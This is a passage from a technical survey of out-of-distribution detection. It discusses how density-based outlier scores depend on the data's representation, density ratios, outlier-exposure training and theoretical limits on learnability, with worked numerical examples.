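For diffusion models, a common score is the reconstruction error after adding and removing noise. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) proves that even an ideal denoiser can reconstruct foreign inputs better than familiar ones. This happens with the narrow and wide normal distributions when the wide one is familiar. With noise of variance 1, the best denoiser for the wide distribution halves each noisy value. Its mean squared error is 0.5 per coordinate on familiar inputs but only 0.31 on foreign ones. It is not the best denoiser for the foreign inputs,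 which adds 0.11 to their error, but they are so much easier to denoise that their error is still lower.

DUO also measures how strongly one of the denoiser's internal layers responds to small changes in the input. It uses only familiar images to choose the layer and the weights of the two measurements. To select the layer, it uses rotated and flipped copies of them in place of foreign images. Over 12 pairs of image collections, its average AUROC was about six percentage points above that of the strongest competing method, and it ran more than 30 times faster. Jaziri and colleagues record several statistics at many noise levels. Their detector matched or beat leading methods on images and tabular data, and could also distinguish different kinds of foreign input.

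### Tables of data

Most of this evidence comes from images. Density models seem to reverse the ranking less often on tabular data. In the ADBench tests by Marszałek and colleagues, a fitted normal mixture and a kernel density estimate both had mean AUROCs above 80%. A general reversal would put these means below 50%, though individual datasets could still have reversals.

The problem can occur even with few columns. When foreign inputs come from a normal distribution half as wide as the familiar one, the exact density has an AUROC of about 0.02 in ten dimensions and 0.30 in one. The result depends on whether the anomalies are concentrated in the dense middle of the data or lie outside it. A faulty sensor that returns wild values is easy to detect by density, but one stuck at its usual average is not.

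## Does the density ranking depend on how the data are represented?

Applying a strictly increasing transform to scores that a detector has already computed keeps their ranking, but transforming the inputs can change it. For example, taking logarithms of payments or changing the brightness scale of photographs loses no information, but it can change which inputs have low density, even when the density is exact in both versions.

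### Stretching the input space

Let f be a smooth, invertible map that turns each input x into z = f(x). The change-of-variables formula gives the density of the new inputs:

p_Z(f(x)) = p(x)/|det J(x)|.

J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of f at x. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f stretches volume around x. In one dimension, this factor is the absolute value of the slope. Stretching a region spreads its probability over more volume, which lowers its density.

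A change of units stretches every region equally. Going from centimetres to millimetres divides every density by 10, so the ranking survives, as it does under any invertible linear map. (A score that merely estimates the density can be more fragile. Rescaling one axis but not the others changes which training points are nearest neighbours.)

A nonlinear map stretches some regions more than others. Take the density p(x) = 2x between 0 and 1:

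| x | Density of x | Density of z = x² | Density of z = x⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 12.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.62 |

Suppose a reading x between 0 and 1 has density 2x. Squaring x divides this density by the slope 2x, so every input has density 1 and they all tie. Taking the fourth power divides it by 4x³, which gives 1/(2x²) and reverses the ranking. A detector that flags the 5% of readings with the lowest density (α = 0.05) therefore flags x below 0.224 if it works with x, but x above 0.975 if it works with x⁴.

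Ordinary data preparation, such as taking logarithms, has the same effect. Suppose the median payment at a shop is 100 euros and the natural logarithms of payments are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The level set that holds 95% of payments is the shortest such interval as measured on the chosen scale. It runs from 14 to 710 euros on the logarithmic scale and from 2.60 to 519 euros on the euro scale. A payment of 5 euros is therefore an outlier only on the logarithmic scale, and a payment of 600 euros only on the euro scale.

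The choice of representation can even decide whether a detector works. In the earlier example of a 1,000-dimensional normal distribution, foreign inputs came from a distribution half as wide and had log-densities about 375 nats higher than familiar ones. In polar coordinates, which describe a point by its distance r from the centre and its angles, the density gains a factor of r^999. Halving r lowers that factor's contribution to the log-density by 692 nats, so the foreign inputs end up about 317 nats below the familiar ones. The AUROC goes from almost 0 to almost 1, although the inputs are the same and both densities are exact.

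### Any ranking from the same data

Le Lan and Dinh prove that a change of representation can produce practically any density ranking. If a density is positive throughout a convex region, and s is any continuous score that stays above some positive number, then some continuous, invertible map gives every input x the new density s(x).

The proof changes only one coordinate. In one dimension, the map is

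f(x) = ∫₀ˣ p(t)/s(t) dt.

Integrating p(x)/s(x) gives a map whose slope is p(x)/s(x). Dividing p(x) by this slope gives the density after the mapping, which is s(x). With p(x) = 2x, choosing s(x) = 1 gives the map x², and choosing s(x) = 1/(2x²) gives x⁴. In more dimensions, the map applies the same integral to the last coordinate and leaves the others unchanged. Le Lan and Dinh use this to give a ball of ordinary inputs density 0.1 and everything else density 1. Density scoring then flags the inputs in the ball, and so does a typicality test on single inputs.

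A second theorem shows that fixing the distribution in advance, for instance by training an encoder whose features follow a standard normal distribution, does not prevent this. In two or more dimensions, for any two points inside the region, some continuous, invertible map swaps them and leaves the distribution unchanged. Such a map can swap a point near the centre of a normal distribution with one far out in its tail. The construction first maps the data to a uniform distribution, then stretches the space linearly so that a ball centred on the midpoint of the two points and containing both fits inside. It then rotates the space inside the ball about the midpoint, turning the two points by half a turn, with the rotation decreasing to zero at the ball's edge. The rotation preserves volume, so the distribution stays uniform, and reversing the earlier steps restores the original density.

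These maps are contrived, and Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely design input features to mislead a detector. But inputs often pass through processing that nobody chose with outliers in mind. Camera makers tune sensors for particular tasks, software compresses the brightness range, and dataset builders shrink images.

Le Lan and Dinh's example with coloured pixels needs no special map. Each pixel is a point in a three-dimensional space of red, green and blue values. Nearly all the pixels are shades of black, spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 10. About one in 1,000 is white, in a cube with sides of length 1, and one in 10,000 is dark grey, in another cube of that size. The black pixels have 1,000 times the probability of the white ones but also 1,000 times the volume, so both have a density of about 0.001. The grey pixels have a density of 0.0001. A density detector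 therefore flags only the grey pixels, which are almost invisible against the black, while a person notices the white ones.

The grey pixels really are rarer, so density is not simply wrong here. The mismatch comes from measuring volume in pixel values, where ten barely distinguishable shades per channel take up a large volume. Halving the spacing between dark shades in each of the three channels would raise the density of black eightfold and leave the density of white unchanged.

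### Should a detector ignore the representation?

Le Lan and Dinh propose the principle that, given unlimited data and model capacity, an anomaly detector should classify an input the same way after any continuous, invertible change of representation. They argue by analogy with classification. A photograph of a cat shows a cat whether the file is a bitmap or another lossless format, so a perfect classifier for one format can be converted into a perfect classifier for the other. A good representation helps when data are scarce, but its influence should vanish as data accumulate. They reason that whether an object is an outlier should likewise depend only on the object.

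The analogy with classification is imperfect because an outlier detector has only the distribution, without the human-supplied labels that stay attached to objects when the format changes. Le Lan and Dinh's own exchange theorem implies that a detector that relies only on the distribution and obeys the principle must accept all interior points or none. If a map swaps interior points a and b while preserving the distribution, the detector must accept the same region before and after. The principle also requires b to receive the verdict given to a, so the two points must have the same status. This applies to every pair of interior points.

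In two or more dimensions, therefore, no detector that uses only the distribution can both obey the principle and reject 5% of such data. One dimension is an exception, because continuous, invertible maps of a line can only preserve or reverse the order of its points. Rejecting the lowest and highest 2.5% of payments gives the interval from 14 to 710 euros on either scale. However, this rule also accepts the empty stretch between two clusters.

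Anyone who wants outliers inside the support must therefore add information, and choosing a representation is a legitimate way to add it. A fraud analyst who takes logarithms assumes that a tenfold difference matters as much at 10 euros as at 1,000. The tissue-trained encoder that Ding and colleagues used to detect tumours also adds information. Järve and colleagues fitted a diffusion model to the features of a pretrained classifier to test whether density fails because of pixel space. Le Lan and Dinh's objection still applies when nobody has justified the choice of representation. Their theorem also covers representations that contain only meaningful variables, since one can stretch the axis for age or size as easily as the axis for a pixel.

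*Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) takes another approach to invariance, using the gradient of the log-density with respect to the model's parameters as the basis for a score. The log-density of a transformed input is log p(x) minus log|det J(x)|, and the second term does not involve the parameters, so the gradient is the same in every representation. This may also explain why maximum likelihood trains good image generators even though the likelihood of a single image is a poor guide to whether it is out-of-distribution.

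The added information now comes from the model family. For a normal model of log-payments with an adjustable mean, the size of the gradient is proportional to the distance between the log-payment and that mean, so a payment of 5 euros looks more unusual than one of 600. For an exponential model of payments in euros, the size of the gradient is proportional to the distance from the mean payment, about 165 euros, so 600 looks more unusual than 5. Neither score depends on the choice of scale, but they rank the two payments in opposite orders.

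### A density needs a reference measure

A density is the probability of a small region divided by the region's size under a reference measure. The map z = x⁴ preserves the probabilities, but the ranking changes because we then measure lengths in z instead of x.

The densities stay the same if we still measure them relative to length in x. A uniform distribution over x between 0 and 1 has density 1/(4x³) in terms of z, and dividing the data's density in z by this gives the original density. At x = 0.2, the result is 12.5/31.25 = 0.4, and at x = 0.9, it is 0.617/0.343 = 1.8.

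Ordinary density scoring is thus a comparison with a uniform background, which is how Bishop interpreted it. The classification method of Steinwart and colleagues makes the background explicit. Limnios and colleagues draw their artificial points uniformly from a cube, so taking logarithms of the features before drawing the points would produce a different ranking. For the same reason, the claim that density is the best score against uniform outliers depends on the representation, since outliers that are uniform in pixel values are generally not uniform in other representations.

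### Categories and tokens in text

For text, the reference measure counts sequences. Renaming the symbols does not change any probability, so the change-of-variables argument does not carry over directly. The ranking depends on what counts as a separate sequence. Le Lan and Dinh mention tokenisation (dividing text into the units a model processes), reducing words to their dictionary forms, and the choice of language.

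Suppose customers write "ok" in 20 ways that differ in capitals and punctuation, each with probability 0.01, and always write "cancel my order" the same way, with probability 0.05. If each exact string is counted separately, "cancel my order" ranks above every form of "ok". If software first removes capitals and punctuation, "ok" has probability 0.2 and ranks above "cancel my order". Merging strings adds their probabilities together, much as compressing a region of continuous data raises the density there.

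A tokeniser that pairs each text with exactly one token sequence, and each sequence with exactly one text, does not change the probabilities of whole texts, but it can change scores that average over tokens. Let text A have probability 10^(−12) and text B 10^(−10). If a tokeniser splits A into six tokens and B into four, their geometric mean probabilities per token are 0.010 and 0.003, so A ranks first. If another splits both into five, the means are 0.004 and 0.010, so B ranks first.

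### Density ratios

A detector can replace the implicit uniform background with a distribution chosen to represent the expected outliers. If that distribution has density r(x), the score is the density ratio p(x)/r(x). A change of representation divides both densities by the same factor, |det J(x)|, so the ratio stays the same. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) recommends paying attention to this invariance in searches for unusual particle collisions, where physicists can describe an event in many coordinate systems, but adds that practical methods may still benefit from well-chosen coordinates.

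The ratio is also closer to what a user wants to know. If a share π of incoming inputs are outliers with density r, Bayes' rule gives the odds that x is one of them:

(π/(1 − π)) · r(x)/p(x).

Li and colleagues point out that, in general, p(x) alone gives no information about r(x)/p(x). For example, an input can be rare among familiar data and even rarer among outliers.

The log-ratio requires an explicit guess about the outliers. In the 1,000-dimensional example, suppose the background is the narrow distribution that the foreign inputs come from. The log-ratio is then 1.5‖x‖² plus a constant, which separates foreign from familiar inputs almost perfectly. But it keeps rising with distance from the centre, so an input a million units away ranks as more ordinary than any familiar one. A background that also gave some probability to distant inputs would correct this, at least as far out as it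 extended.

Researchers have tried many backgrounds. Le Lan and Dinh list the familiar distribution blurred by noise, a broader mixture that includes the familiar distribution, and the distribution implied by a compression program. Serrà and colleagues' complexity correction uses the last kind, because adding an image's compressed size to its log-density amounts to dividing its density by the probability that the compressor implicitly assigns to the image.

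### What detectors trained on outliers estimate

Estimating two densities and dividing them is unnecessary. Bitterwolf and colleagues, in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that the ratio ranks inputs exactly as the best possible classifier between familiar data and training outliers does. That classifier outputs

c(x) = p(x)/(p(x) + λr(x)),

where λ is the number of outliers per familiar input. For any positive λ, c(x) is a strictly increasing function of p(x)/r(x). With uniform noise as the outliers, the ranking is that of p(x). Bitterwolf and colleagues consider this further evidence against plain density for images, since learning to tell photographs from noise need not teach a network much about other photographs.

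Some methods trained on outliers rank by c(x) alone, including the fine-tuned energy score and a classifier with one extra class for outliers, scored by the probability of that class. Outlier Exposure instead trains a classifier to spread its probability evenly over its K ordinary classes whenever it receives an outlier, then uses the highest class probability as the score. At the optimum, this score is

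1/K + c(x)·(m(x) − 1/K),

where m(x) is the highest class probability given that x is familiar. It mixes two questions, whether the input is familiar and whether its class is clear. Take a classifier of cats and dogs. A photograph that shows both animals might have c = 0.9 and m = 0.55, and a blurred picture of something cat-like might have c = 0.5 and m = 1. Ranking by c puts the photograph of both animals first, but Outlier Exposure gives it 0.545 and the blurred picture 0.75. Neither score depends on the representation, because c and m are both probabilities given the input.

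To compare the methods, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained them on CIFAR-10 with a large collection of web photographs as the outliers. The table shows FPR95 in per cent, where the mean covers seven test collections:

| Detector | Mean | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, no outliers | 53.0 | 47.9 | 60.4 |
| Separate classifier for c(x) | 23.5 | 6.2 | 83.8 |
| c(x) learned jointly with the classes | 19.6 | 4.7 | 77.5 |
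| Joint training, scored by c(x)·m(x) | 16.0 | 8.6 | 58.8 |
| Outlier Exposure | 15.2 | 9.6 | 54.1 |

Training on outliers helped greatly on average, but the two detectors that used only c(x) did worse on CIFAR-100 than a classifier trained without outliers. CIFAR-100 photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10 more closely than house numbers do. Class information partly made up for the background's poor fit.

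Li and colleagues found a similar dependence on the choice of outliers. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra class for everything else. It detected bottles and cans as outliers but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. In another test, Outlier Exposure improved detection of most datasets of new classes but not of handwritten digits. It also cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of the familiar classes, which users would normally want the network to classify.

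### Limits on every score

In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove that no score can work against every foreign distribution, even with perfect knowledge of p. They assume only that the score gives different inputs the same value often enough to matter. One can then build a foreign distribution by moving probability among inputs with equal scores. This leaves the distribution of scores unchanged, so at every threshold the detector flags equal shares of foreign and familiar inputs.

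If the in-distribution data follow a two-dimensional standard normal distribution, we can create foreign inputs by drawing points from it and rotating each one about the origin until its coordinates are equal and positive. This doesn't change a point's distance from the origin, so its density under the normal distribution stays the same. The foreign inputs all lie on a single ray, which is easy to see in a plot, but their densities have the same distribution as those of the in-distribution data, so using density as the outlier score gives an AUROC of 0.5.

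Zhang and colleagues also show with images that a wrong density model can detect outliers better than the right one. The familiar data were samples from a trained Glow model, so the true density was known. A second Glow model, briefly trained on 40,000 of those samples, fitted them worse than the first (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45) but detected celebrity portraits better (AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96).

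Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study what a detector can learn from familiar examples alone. They call detection learnable if some method's expected error approaches the lowest its available rules allow as the training set grows, at a single rate for every permitted pair of familiar and outlier distributions. If all pairs are permitted, detection is not learnable for any set of rules that offers a real choice. For example, suppose familiar inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and half of all incoming inputs are outliers, which occupy either the lower half of the interval or the upper half. The training data are identical in both cases, but rejecting the lower half gives an error rate of 25% if the outliers are there and 75% if they are in the upper half.

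### Outliers outside the support

The problem in that example comes from overlap, which the support-based definition of Yoon and colleagues avoids. Their definition is also invariant, because a density of zero divided by any stretching factor is still zero. Zhang and colleagues use this invariance to answer Le Lan and Dinh. No change of representation can give an input outside the support a higher density than one inside it. So if images of house numbers lie outside the support of CIFAR-10, the exact density separates them in every representation, and the observed failures are errors of estimation.

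Zhang and colleagues admit that nobody can test whether the supports are disjoint. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even the slightest Gaussian noise on the images would make the supports overlap. Practical density models also assign positive density to every input, so a detector must use a positive density level, and the ranking again depends on the representation.

Disjoint supports do not make detection learnable either. Fang and colleagues prove this for sets of rules that have a finite VC dimension but can reject any given input and accept infinitely many. For ordinary fully connected networks, detection with disjoint supports is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a detector could then learn just by memorising the training inputs and rejecting everything else. Its expected error on familiar inputs would be at most about N/(2.7n)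 for N possible inputs and n examples. For 32-by-32 colour images, N is about 10^7,398, so this bound is uninformative for any realistic n.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri strengthen the negative result and then find ways to avoid it. They consider a weaker standard, non-uniform learnability, which lets the number of examples needed depend on the distribution. Disjoint supports do not guarantee even this weaker standard, because the outliers might all fall on a single point that familiar inputs never occupy, and a finite sample cannot reveal which unseen point it is. This result disproved a conjecture from an earlier version of Fang and colleagues' work.

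Further assumptions make detection possible:

| Assumption in addition to disjoint supports | Learnable non-uniformly? | Learnable at one rate for all? |
|---|---|---|
| Known minimum gap between the supports | Yes | If the familiar support has bounded size |
| Known limit on how fast either density can change | Yes | If the familiar support has bounded size |
| Convex familiar support, two or more dimensions | No | No |
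| Convex familiar support and a familiar density | Yes | No |

If the gap between familiar inputs and outliers is known, the detector accepts every input within that distance of a training example, and so never accepts an outlier. If the support of the familiar distribution is convex, it accepts the smallest convex region around the examples. If the familiar density cannot change too quickly, the detector estimates it and accepts the regions where it is high enough, which form a density level set. Under this assumption, inputs with clearly positive density cannot lie next to outliers, because the density would have to fall to zero too fast.

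Changing the representation can change the size of a gap, the smoothness of a density and the convexity of a region, but not whether two supports are disjoint. Suppose familiar readings lie between 0.1 and 1 and outliers between 0 and 0.02. A detector that accepts everything within 0.05 of a training example rejects all the outliers. If we replace each reading x with x⁴, the gap shrinks from 0.08 to about 0.0001, and with enough training examples near the lower end, the same rule accepts every outlier.
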